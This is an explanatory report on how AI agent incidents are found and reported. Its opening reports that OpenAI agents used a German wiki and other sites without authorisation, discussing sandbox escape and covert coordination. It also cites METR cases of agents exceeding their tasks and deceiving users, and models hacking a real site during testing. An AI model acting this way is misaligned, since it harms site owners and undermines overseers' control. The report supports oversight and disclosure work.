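Several pieces of evidence suggested that the editors were AI agents linked to OpenAI. They worked faster than people can and concentrated on the kind of technical question that companies use to test models. About half chose names that suggested OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Server logs showed that much of the activity came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and that OpenAI employees had visited repeatedly.

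Most of this evidence is weak on its own. Anyone can call themselves OpenAIResearcher, and Azure has a vast number of customers. The employees' visits are stronger evidence, but the employees may simply have heard about the site. Together the clues made a good case. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reported that OpenAI then confirmed the agents were its own.

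The posts could also be misread, because the researchers could not see the agents' reasoning, which only OpenAI held, and had to make educated guesses about what the agents had been doing. Ars Technica said the exercise was probably a test of hacking ability, but De Marzo and colleagues, working from the full record, found that the tasks were about looking up statistics.

Early reports also differed on the size of the episode, with counts ranging from about 15,000 to 18,000 posts. The data the researchers released contains 14,591 revisions across four related wikis, all but about 1,200 of them on the largest. After removing accounts that belonged to people, De Marzo and colleagues were left with 13,661 edits under 3,099 names. An agent could change its name partway through, so the number of names is not the number of agents.

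The data exist because the wiki's operator cooperated and had records of the pages that the moderator had deleted. Small websites often keep little history, and an owner who deletes spam has no reason to save it. De Marzo and colleagues warn that the next episode of this kind may leave nothing to analyse.

### What OpenAI knew, and when

OpenAI has not said when it learned of the activity on DseWiki. The outside evidence supports two different dates.

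The earlier date is about 22 June. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the edits stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers concluded that employees had probably found out and shut the agents down. This is reasonable, but the test might also have been due to end. One more burst of edits, on a different subject, came on 1 and 2 July.

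The later date comes from two people inside the company, who told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks" before 4 September and had kept it quiet while executives dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. Both accounts could be true if the staff who stopped the agents in June did not tell senior officials until later. If the earlier date is right, somebody at OpenAI knew about the incident more than ten weeks before the public did and about two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in started.

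OpenAI's reply changed over the following days. On 4 September a spokesperson said that the company could not comment meaningfully on a report it had not read, since Reuters and the researchers had declined to share it in advance. The spokesperson also said that the German activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that incident. Four people had told Reuters that some staff, including legal advisers, resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI said that claims that its lawyers discouraged investigation were false.

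The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed what it now called the "wiki incident". It described the episode as misalignment, meaning an AI system had failed to follow human intentions, and said it resembled cases the company had already disclosed. It also said the industry had no standard for reporting such behaviour, and promised to publish a framework within weeks. De Marzo and colleagues note that OpenAI had already reported, in August, that agents had been leaving notes on outside websites since May. No site operator, including DseWiki's, would have learned from that general remark that their own site was affected.

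OpenAI did not need an agreed industry standard to write to the people cleaning up after its agents, though it was right that none existed. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, said on 9 September that the company had not been in touch. By then DseWiki's operator had spent hours removing the agents' pages.

### The search for other sites

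Publishing the data let other people join in. Within hours of the report, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the data to his own AI agent and told it to look elsewhere for the same odd names and repeated phrases. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group that organises on the chat platform Discord. By 10 September the group had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

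In *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, Satter and Seetharaman describe Reuters' review of work by six separate investigators or groups. Some investigators searched for strings of text that had appeared on both DseWiki and other sites at around the same time. Others looked for similar usernames, or for messages about the same obscure questions, such as cancer rates in Iowa. Everyone Reuters interviewed agreed that there were more than ten further sites, but their totals differed. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18. Von Arx, whose group had credible reports of 23, said, "We have no idea how much is out there."

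The matching worked partly because the agents copied one another. De Marzo and colleagues broke the usernames of 1,201 agents into parts, such as "Open", "Helper" and "Scout", and found that only 256 of the 4,128 parts were different. New agents tended to make their names from what they had just seen on the page or in the list of recent edits. Thousands of agents therefore left similar traces, which helped people searching for them. Agents without a shared noticeboard would probably have been harder to connect.

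Most of the finds were small. Agents made close to 30 edits between May and July to a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts high school teacher had set up in 2008. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, also reported more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites. Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer and former congressional aide, traced some activity to Vanderbilt University in Tennessee, where a public statistics page listed tens of thousands of requests for a single news address. The requests had also left somebody's access key for an FBI crime database in a publicly readable log. The exposure was minor because the database was meant for public statistics, but the key's owner was unlikely to find it on a university's traffic page.

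These findings are less certain than the original one. Volunteers could read what the agents had posted, but in most cases could not tell which company had been running them, and many of the matches have not been independently confirmed. A hoaxer could also copy the agents' names now that they are public. Posts reliably dated before 4 September are safer evidence, because a hoaxer would not yet have had the report to copy from. OpenAI did not say how many sites its agents had used, but said its own wider review had found nothing of the same severity or scale as the Hugging Face incident.

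Larger organisations have better records of what happens on their systems. On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a shared note-taking tool and burdened its servers with millions of requests. *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026) points out that Wikimedia discovered this itself and that OpenAI had not reported it. A teacher with an 18-year-old class wiki has no staff to monitor it. None of the small-site owners Reuters contacted replied, and some may still not know what happened.

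Automatic monitoring of the news does not close this gap, because it starts only after somebody has found an incident and told reporters. It can also introduce errors. The OECD's monitor, which uses AI to summarise news reports about AI incidents, created at least two entries for the DseWiki case. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) places the events in spring 2024, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates their start to May 2023. Both years are wrong, so a researcher who used these entries to count incidents by year would count one case twice and put it in the wrong years.

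### Who can see what

DseWiki was unusually visible because the agents wrote on public pages under names that pointed to their developer. Most evidence about AI incidents is in places fewer people can access.

| Evidence | Who can see it | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public traces, such as posts, edits and open logs | Anyone, until somebody deletes them | What an agent wrote, and when | Often who ran the agent, and always what it did elsewhere |
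| Victims' logs | The owner of the affected system, and anyone the owner chooses to show | Where requests came from and what they did | Why the agent did it; small sites may keep few logs |
| User conversations | The user and the company that provides the service | Harm to one person, in detail | How many other people had the same experience |
| A developer's internal records | Staff, evaluators they invite, and authorities with legal powers | Instructions, reasoning and every action that the system recorded | Anything that nobody recorded, and anything in the logs that nobody looks for |
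| Copies of open-weight models run privately | Whoever runs the copy | Everything, if that person keeps logs | For everyone else, all but the effects on other systems |

Hardly anyone sees an incident from more than one position at a time. The moderator of DseWiki had the victim's view, and Von Arx's group began with what was public. The case became clear only when the group combined public posts with the operator's records. With an open-weight model, outsiders may have no such records to use. The original developer has no log of what a private copy does, so outsiders have to rely on what its victims notice.

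METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gives some idea of how much remains inside companies. It lists 44 cases in which AI agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. METR assembled them for its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models.

| How METR learned of the incident | Number |
|---|---|
| Its own tests of models that companies had shared with it | 18 |
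| Anthropic's system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared a case anonymously | 2 |

None of the 44 cases came from a victim or from a stranger who happened to find a trace. This is partly because METR drew on its own tests and on documents that described an incident in enough detail, which are mostly company documents. DseWiki shows that outsiders can find such cases too. But without METR's access, the first 18 would probably have stayed unknown, and the public learned of the other 26 only because companies chose to share them.

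The number does not measure how often agents misbehave. In its own tests, METR judged more than 100 solutions to be cheating, but it listed only those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. It also left out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

Users would not have caught all of these cases either. In 25 of the 44, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone about it, and in 5 of those it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look, leaving them with nothing to report. But the agents did not effectively disable any monitoring or erase their logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring by the companies could have caught every case.

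Some incidents affect nothing outside the developer. At the end of July, Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI was investigating further failures to contain its agents. One source said these were limited and that none of the agents seemed to have left OpenAI's network. If that is right, the failures left no public trace and harmed nobody outside the company who might have reported them.

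Testers invited by AI companies can see some things that outsiders cannot. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes a case uncovered by Irregular, which tests OpenAI's models. The exercise involved an invented company that happened to share its name with a real website. The models had internet access by mistake and broke into the real site. The website's owner might have noticed a break-in, but could not have known that it began as a test of an AI model.

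Explaining an incident takes more access than noticing one, and searching the web can't replace that access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks independent researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples of the same behaviour.

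Developers hold the best evidence, but it helps only if someone examines it in time. In the July intrusion, at least a week passed before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

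## Reporting a flaw or an incident

The person who notices a problem can rarely fix it, so they have to tell someone who can. Even if the moderator of DseWiki had realised that AI agents were filling the site with pages, he or she would have had no obvious place to report it. Software security has a procedure for such cases, called coordinated disclosure, which researchers are now adapting to AI. The finder first tells those who can fix the flaw, and the public hears about it after an agreed time.

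### From private report to public notice

The details vary from one organisation to another, but there are usually six steps:

1. The finder works out who maintains the software. Many companies and projects publish a security contact.
2. The finder sends a private report with enough detail for a stranger to reproduce the problem.
3. The maintainers confirm that the problem exists and judge how serious it is.
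4. Both sides agree on a publication date. CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after the first report, and Google's Project Zero research team gives vendors 90 days.
5. The maintainers write a fix and test it, often with the finder's help.
6. They release the fix along with a public notice. The notice carries a CVE number, an entry in a shared catalogue that lets everyone refer to the flaw by the same name.

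Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), he described how the project handled reports of suspected security flaws. Seven experienced maintainers received three or four reports a week and usually replied within an hour. They dismissed most reports quickly and moved ordinary bugs to a public list. Only a small fraction were real security flaws, and for those the maintainers worked with the finder to determine the severity and develop a first fix.

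The agreed publication date is a compromise. If the finder published at once, attackers would read the notice before anyone had a fix. But waiting as long as the vendor liked could leave customers exposed for years, and someone less scrupulous might find the same flaw in the meantime.

When many vendors share a flaw, the finder may not know who they all are. A coordinator such as CERT/CC can identify the affected vendors, give them all the same information and try to get them to agree on one publication date, because a vendor that publishes early reveals the flaw in everyone else's products. Each additional vendor also makes a leak more likely. If each of 20 vendors independently had a 2% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about one in three.

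### Log4Shell

Log4j is a free program that records what other software is doing. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a US nonprofit. In 2013 they accepted a feature that let Log4j look up information on other computers while writing a log entry. This feature let an attacker make a server fetch and run the attacker's code by getting a specially written line of text into the log, for example by typing it into a login box. Thousands of software packages contained Log4j by the time anyone reported the flaw, which became known as Log4Shell.

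The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) reconstructs what happened next. The US government set up the Board to study major cyber incidents, and this was its first review.

| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November | A security engineer at Alibaba Cloud in China emails Apache a description of the flaw and a working demonstration |
| 29–30 November | Apache's developers begin discussing fixes on public web pages |
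| 1 December | The earliest known use of the flaw begins, apparently a test of the engineer's demonstration |
| 5–6 December | Apache adds a fix to the public code and marks a candidate release, but issues no security notice |
| 9 December | BoundaryX, a Chinese security company, posts a partly redacted screenshot of an attack on WeChat. The engineer alerts Apache, and reports of real attacks appear on Twitter |
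| 10 December | Apache releases the fixed version early and publishes the CVE entry. NIST rates the flaw 10 out of 10 for severity |
| 13 December | Alibaba informs China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |
| 14–28 December | Researchers report further flaws, and Apache issues three more releases |

The engineer followed the accepted procedure and Apache had an upgrade ready in 16 days, but attacks still began before most users knew about it. The weak point was the fix itself, because open-source developers usually work in public and anyone watching the Log4j code could see what they were repairing. Apache had considered keeping the flaw secret until everyone affected was ready, but decided this was impractical for such widely used software. The Board thought it reasonable to suppose that BoundaryX, or someone connected to it, had worked out the flaw from the candidate release,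 but BoundaryX did not answer its questions. The Board suggested that projects like this may have to warn users as soon as a fix becomes visible.

Apache could not notify its users because it did not know who they were. Many organisations did not know they were using Log4j, since it was often built into products they had bought. CISA published a list of affected products. The researcher Kevin Beaumont and the Dutch government's cybersecurity centre helped to set it up, and many other researchers extended it. One US federal department spent 33,000 hours on Log4Shell, or about 16 years of full-time work for one person.

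Outsiders also added to the confusion. Five days after the Log4j flaw became public, the internet company Cloudflare saw 400 attempts a second to exploit it. Researchers were scanning for vulnerable servers at the same time, and many organisations could not tell the researchers from attackers. Advice came from social media, vendors and governments, and each new Log4j release made some of it obsolete.

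The Board learned of no significant attack on critical infrastructure and concluded that attackers had used the flaw less than many experts had predicted. It may have missed some attacks, because many victims kept no record of them and few had a duty to report them. The Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. It found that an experienced security reviewer could have caught the flaw in 2013, but the volunteers who ran the project had no money for one.

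### What happened to Alibaba Cloud

On 22 December 2021, The Hindu reported, citing state-backed Chinese media, that the ministry had suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud. The ministry was to reconsider the suspension after six months, depending on the company's internal reforms. The ministry had reportedly heard about the flaw from a third party.

Chinese rules require makers of network products to report flaws in those products to the ministry within two days. The Board calculated that Alibaba, whose own products included Log4j, reported the Log4j flaw 17 days late.

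Alibaba was reportedly suspended for failing to tell the ministry promptly, though some accounts treat the suspension as a punishment for telling Apache first. The two-day rule did not forbid Alibaba from telling both. The reported reason is unconfirmed. The Chinese government did not answer the Board's question about a sanction, and its official statement called Alibaba's report to the software provider "worthy of recognition".

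The Board still worried that the case would discourage researchers in China from reporting flaws abroad. It also feared that the two-day rule would give the Chinese government a supply of unfixed flaws to use in its hacking operations. A law that made AI researchers tell any government about a flaw before a fix existed would carry a similar risk.

### Why AI flaws fit the procedure badly

Coordinated disclosure assumes that a flaw has an identifiable owner, that others can reproduce it and that somebody can repair it. All three assumptions are less reliable for AI models.

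Developers train their models on similar data with similar methods, so a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. The same model may also be available through a website, an API and other companies' products. Someone who sees a coding assistant misbehave may not know whether the fault is in the model or in the software the product's maker built around it. Someone who finds a flaw may therefore have to contact several competing companies.

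Reproducing a flaw is difficult because a model normally chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a dangerous answer once and harmless answers the next nine times. Companies also change hosted models without telling users. Longpre and colleagues point out that the person who found a flaw may then be unable to show that it existed.

A developer can't repair a model by changing a few lines of code, as a programmer often can with ordinary software. It can retrain the model, filter its inputs and outputs, or take away some of its tools, but these measures usually make a failure rarer without ruling it out. The developer therefore has to judge statistically whether a flaw is fixed. If it tries a prompt *n* times and sees no failures, it can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that a failure occurs less than once in 1,000 attempts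 takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure, and a reworded prompt might still cause one. The date for publishing the flaw has to depend on something other than a finished patch, such as an agreed failure rate or a fixed number of days.

A public exercise at DEF CON 32, a 2024 hacker conference, tested a procedure for reporting flaws in AI models. Participants received documents stating what a model was meant to do and had to submit statistically valid evidence that it did otherwise. An independent panel settled disputes between the participants and the vendor.

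### One report for many recipients

Longpre and many of the same co-authors had proposed a broader system in 2025, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They wanted researchers to use a standard report and follow common rules of conduct. Developers would accept reports on all kinds of flaws and protect researchers who followed the rules, and a coordination centre would pass reports to everyone affected. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how reports could be routed by tags, with organisations subscribing to the tags that concern them. For example, Meta could subscribe to tags naming its models, and a government agency could subscribe to a cybersecurity tag.

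FLARE-AI is a working attempt at part of this plan. To design it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The systems had little in common. OpenAI's form on the Bugcrowd platform had 7 fields, while the one run by MITRE, a US nonprofit, had 53. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Recipients said they urgently needed to know whether a finder had made the flaw public or was about to, but only CERT/CC and Google asked. Many AI researchers did not know that developers had their own reporting channels.

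A person using FLARE-AI first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the last is yes, the form stops and directs the person to specialist authorities, because possessing or sending such material can be a crime even when it is evidence. Otherwise, the answers determine which other fields appear. Six are compulsory, and the longest version of the form has about 30.

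FLARE-AI then produces a report that people and software can read. The finder can download it without leaving a copy on the server, or send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. When the report names a model, FLARE-AI suggests recipients connected with it.

There is little evidence yet of how well the form works, and nobody has measured whether it brings in more reports or leads to faster fixes. Security researchers tried early versions on flaws they had found themselves, and the designers changed the form in response. Companies still have to file their required reports to regulators separately.

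### What a good report contains

The report below is invented, and so are the company and its product. It is about a calendar assistant that sometimes sends an invitation when the user asked only for a draft.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| System and version | Fernhill Planner, running the model Fernhill 3.1 |
| Access and location | Website, standard paid account, Ireland |
| Date | 3 November 2026, 10:00 to 12:30 UTC |
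| Expected behaviour | The assistant drafts an invitation and waits for approval, as its help page promises |
| Observed behaviour | It sends the invitation without approval if the user's notes contain the word "confirmed" |
| Steps to reproduce | Start a new conversation, paste in the attached notes, and ask for a draft invitation |
| Frequency | 14 of 50 conversations; 0 of 50 after removing the word "confirmed" |
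| Other systems | A competitor's assistant did the same in 6 of 50 conversations; its developer has this report too |
| Harm so far | None known; all test invitations went to the finder's second account |
| Possible misuse | Someone with access to shared notes could add the word to trigger unwanted invitations |
| Evidence | Links to the 100 conversations and a screen recording, with no one else's personal data |
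| Publication | Not yet public; the finder proposes to publish in 60 days |

The frequency is the most useful entry. At a failure rate of 28%, an engineer who tried the steps three times would see nothing wrong about 37% of the time, and might reject the report. The 50 conversations without the word "confirmed" also help, because they suggest what triggers the behaviour. The developer needs the version and access route to know which of its many configurations to test.

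This is a report of a flaw, since nothing has gone wrong outside a test. If the assistant had sent a real customer's invitation, the finder would need to add who received it and what resulted. An outsider reporting an incident will often leave some entries blank. DseWiki's moderator, for example, could have supplied page addresses, times and server logs, but not the name of the model or the instructions it had received.

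### Where to send it

| Recipient | Suitable for | What it can do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Flaws in its own models and products | Change or withdraw a hosted model | Seldom publishes reports or shares them with competitors |
| A bug bounty, which pays for valid reports | Mostly security flaws | Reward the finder and pass the report to engineers | Often excludes bias, harmful content and misuse |
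| CERT/CC | Security flaws, especially shared ones | Contact several vendors privately | Cannot force a vendor to act |
| The AI Incident Database | Harm or near harm that is already public | Keep a public record and group similar cases | Cannot fix anything |
| The OECD monitor | Incidents in the news | Classify news reports and show trends | Has offered the public no reporting form |
| A regulator | Serious harm or a suspected breach of the law | Investigate or impose penalties, where the law allows | May cover only a narrow range of incidents |

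A finder often needs more than one of these channels. If DseWiki's moderator had known the facts, they would have urgently needed to message OpenAI, which could stop the agents, and could have submitted a database entry afterwards. A bug bounty would have been a poor fit. When Longpre and colleagues surveyed the main programmes, Anthropic's bounty for model safety was open only to invited researchers, and Google's covered three of the four types of prompt attack it defined.

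Anyone who finds a new, unfixed flaw should report it to the developer or a coordinator before contacting a public database, since attackers would see a public entry too. This order matters less for events that have already harmed people, because secrecy protects nobody once attackers know about the flaw, and other potential victims may need the warning.

### Seven choices behind a reporting system

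In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) studied incident reporting in nine US industries and identified seven choices that designers of a reporting system have to make. The table below uses them to compare the Aviation Safety Reporting System (which many experts regard as the best voluntary scheme), the AI Incident Database, and California's SB 53.

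| Choice | Aviation system | AI Incident Database | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning | Learning | Mainly accountability |
| Who reports to whom | Aviation workers to NASA | Anyone to a nonprofit's editors | Frontier developers and the public to a state office |
| Kind of incident | Safety | Safety, security and rights | Safety and security |
| How far the risk has gone | Hazards, near misses and harm | Near harm and harm | Mostly harm |
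| Voluntary or compulsory | Voluntary | Voluntary | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for the public |
| Reporter's identity | NASA removes it | Reporter may stay anonymous | The state knows which developer reported |
| What follows | NASA shares safety lessons | Editors publish accepted reports | The state can share reports with other authorities and publishes summaries |

A reporting system's purpose constrains most of its other design choices. Few people will volunteer their own mistakes to an agency that can fine them for those mistakes. NASA runs the aviation reporting system because it does not regulate airlines, and the regulator has agreed, with some exceptions, not to use the reports for enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. Wei and Heim therefore think a government that wants both learning and accountability may need a separate system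 for each.

The aviation model may not transfer to AI. A similar scheme for US railways, also run by NASA, attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share details of their models, and incidents may involve any industry that uses those models. If developers didn't take part, the greatest loss would probably be reports of near misses. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm, so a system that collected only serious cases would have missed nearly all the incidents.

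Public databases cannot make up for this by themselves. Most of the AI Incident Database's leading contributors come from civil society, and few reports contain the technical detail needed to find a cause.

### Who must report, and who may

In November 2025 Wei and Heim counted four jurisdictions that required incident reporting specifically for general-purpose AI: China, the European Union, California and South Korea.

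California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which in practice means the leading developers. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers that fail to report face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

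Members of the public may report to the same office, so outsiders in California have an official channel. It covers only critical safety incidents, though, and the law defines these too narrowly to include most of what outsiders have found so far, such as the agents on DseWiki. The state keeps the reports confidential and is due to publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027, so other possible victims would not get a prompt warning.

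Under one of the two reporting duties in the European Union's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models that the Act classes as posing "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. This duty began in August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce it from August 2026.

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to tell a national authority about a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and 2 days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Providers can file an incomplete report first and add details later. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules on which Article 73 depends, to December 2027 for many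 systems.

Members of the public may complain to a national authority if they think somebody has broken the Act. This is narrower than a right to report incidents, because an AI system can harm someone even when its provider has followed every rule.

Evidence from data breaches suggests that mandatory reporting can help, but that companies exploit gaps in the definitions. Wei and Heim cite research on US states that required companies to report breaches to the attorney general. Consumer complaints about identity theft there fell by about 10% on average. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies in those states did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13% in states that closed this loophole. SB 53 could create a similar gap because it covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury.

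### Threats, bans and safe harbour

Testing a model's safeguards often means breaking its terms of use, and a careful researcher may look the same in a company's logs as someone trying to cause harm. Researchers therefore risk a ban, which ends their research, and fear of a lawsuit can keep them from starting. In January 2024, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen wrote in IEEE Spectrum that the image generator Midjourney had produced near copies of scenes from well-known films. According to their article, the company banned Southen after he reported his first results, and banned him again when he continued from a new account.

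The usual protection for researchers is a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban them for testing a system in good faith and within stated rules. Typical rules require them to use their own accounts, avoid other people's data, stop once they have enough evidence and give the developer time to respond. Software companies have offered such promises for years, often as part of their bug bounties.

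Companies might object that criminals will claim to be researchers. A safe harbour can address this by judging what people did. Someone who sold stolen data, or told nobody about a flaw until the company caught them using it, has broken the rules whatever they say about their motives. Requiring researchers to get permission first would make it easier to tell them from criminals, but it would also let a company refuse the researchers most likely to embarrass it.

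A company's promise binds only that company, so a researcher who finds a flaw shared by five developers' models needs protection from all five. This is why the 2025 proposal called for common rules. A company also cannot promise that prosecutors will not bring charges. In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to charge people under the main computer-crime law for good-faith security research. A later administration can change this policy, and it does not clearly cover someone who tests a chatbot for bias or dangerous medical advice.

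Legal protection seems to affect whether people report. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Doctors reporting on their own hospitals are in a different position from outsiders testing a company's model, and people who say they would report may not do so, but the result is consistent with experience in aviation.

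### When reports arrive faster than people can check them

Encouraging people to report flaws can also bring in false reports. In 2025, the curl project began receiving long, detailed reports, written with AI, about flaws that did not exist. The share of reports that curl confirmed fell from over 15% to under 5%, according to a Russian-language news item on LINUX.ORG.RU, *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026). The team therefore had to check at least 20 reports to find one real flaw, up from about 7.

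curl paid for valid reports, so a guess cost the sender almost nothing and might earn money. LWN, a news site about free software, describes what Stenberg tried first. He made reporters declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Those he banned could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked a little better, though not well enough. At the end of January 2026 curl ended the bounty.

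The worthless reports soon disappeared. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the share of reports confirmed as flaws was back to 15 or 16%. Ending the payments probably deterred people who had been guessing, but AI tools were also improving quickly, so it is impossible to tell from curl's experience how much each contributed. Developers of more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same rise in good AI-assisted reports.

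The good reports were a bigger burden, because there were about twice as many as in 2025 and the team could not dismiss them. In October, in *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) rejected the suggestion that curl should disregard anything written with AI. The reports were usually accurate, though much too wordy, and ignoring a real flaw would leave users exposed. The team had already refused all security reports throughout July so that its members could rest.

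In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) announced a larger change on 20 October. From 26 October, people had to report flaws of low or medium severity publicly, where anyone could help assess and fix them. Only serious flaws would stay private. Over 90% of earlier submissions had fallen below that threshold. He accepted that attackers would have slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws. The policy depends on judging severity correctly from the start, since a critical flaw reported publicly would be visible before its fix was available, as Log4Shell was. Stenberg thought the risk of misjudgment was small because researchers almost never understate the severity of what they find.

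An AI developer's own scanning service soon tested the new policy. On 5 November Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, which curl had asked to join, sent the project 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reported the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

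Of the 45 reports, 41 identified a real problem, but few of those problems threatened security. The one report that was completely wrong recommended a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it described. Two weeks later, eleven of the bugs were still unfixed, and Stenberg was considering whether to stay in the programme.

People who receive reports of AI flaws should expect the same. Large developers can hire staff to check reports and can use their own models to sort out duplicates, but small incident databases have far fewer people. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* now asks reporters to explain the problem briefly in their own words, which takes an honest finder a few minutes. For AI flaws, a recipient could also ask for a measured failure rate and saved conversations, which someone who had never run the test would have to fabricate.

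Tools such as FLARE-AI could make the flood of reports worse. Sending one report to a dozen organisations saves the finder time, but if the report is wrong, a dozen teams waste time checking it. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that people could abuse the routing if nobody controls access to it. A coordinator could check each report once before passing it on, but it would need paid staff, and urgent reports would have to wait in the same queue as the rest.

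## Forming a trusted group and keeping it going

Once a report has reached everyone it affects, those people may have to work together for weeks. They will need to exchange logs, victims' names and details of unfixed flaws, any of which a criminal or a competitor could use. Security responders usually do this in a trust group, a closed circle of vetted people who share sensitive information by agreed rules. The Conficker group's mailing list was an early example with many members.

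### Whom to let in

Many trust groups grow by personal introduction. A member proposes someone, one or two others confirm that they know the person, and anyone may object. This is quick among people who have worked together, and it lets members check whether the candidate has kept information confidential before, which no document can show. But it tends to leave out people the founders don't know, as happened in the response to Conficker. For example, the owner of a small website overrun by AI agents may have the best evidence but know nobody in the group.

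A group can instead vet applicants by role, checking that each one really works for a hospital, a registry or an AI developer, for example by writing to an address at that organisation. Strangers can then join quickly, and the group can explain to critics why each member is there. However, a job title is weak evidence of discretion, and vetting by role excludes independent researchers, who did much of the tracing of OpenAI's agents across the web.

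Neither vouching nor a record of contributions reliably stops a patient impostor. "Jia Tan", who planted the XZ Utils backdoor, had made useful contributions for more than two years beforehand and would have found people willing to vouch. Groups therefore need to limit what newcomers can see and be willing to remove people.

The COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition mostly avoided the problem by checking contributions rather than contributors. It began with a tweet in March 2020 and had more than 4,000 participants four months later. Sophos AI's *Lessons learned from building a 4000 member cybersecurity volunteer organization* (2020) describes how hundreds of volunteers submitted suspicious web addresses to a free exchange. Software then tested whether each address was still active and malicious, and the coalition published an updated blocklist every ten minutes. Quad9, a free service that looks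 up internet addresses and refuses to connect users to dangerous ones, adopted the list and blocked more than 10 million attempts to load malicious content, though a single infected computer can make thousands of attempts.

This approach suits information that software can check and that everyone may see. In *Sharing Is Caring*, Jesus, Bains and Chang argue for using it more, because most threat data comes from specialised businesses with a commercial interest in not sharing that data publicly. The approach would not work for a victim's logs or for a prompt that still defeats a model's safeguards.

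### Size, leaders and staff

Each choice has its own typical way of going wrong, and members can often see the signs before the group fails.

| Choice | For the first option | For the second option | Signs of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction or role | Members know whom they can trust | Strangers in useful jobs can join | Useful people say nobody asked them, or members stop posting anything sensitive |
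| Small or large | Decisions are quick and leaks are rarer | More skills, languages and contacts | Nobody knows anyone at the company that matters, or the real discussion moves to private chats |
| Consensus or named leaders | Volunteers accept decisions they helped to make | Somebody can decide in the middle of the night | The same question comes back every week, or people leave after a decision they never saw coming |
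| Volunteers only or paid staff | There is no payroll to fund | Somebody does the dull work every day | Routine tasks slip and organisers burn out, or fundraising takes over |

A group's size affects its ability to keep secrets more than people may expect. If each member independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking a particular document, a group of 12 would leak it about 1% of the time and a group of 1,400 about 75% of the time. A large group can still keep secrets if it shares each one only with the few people who need it.

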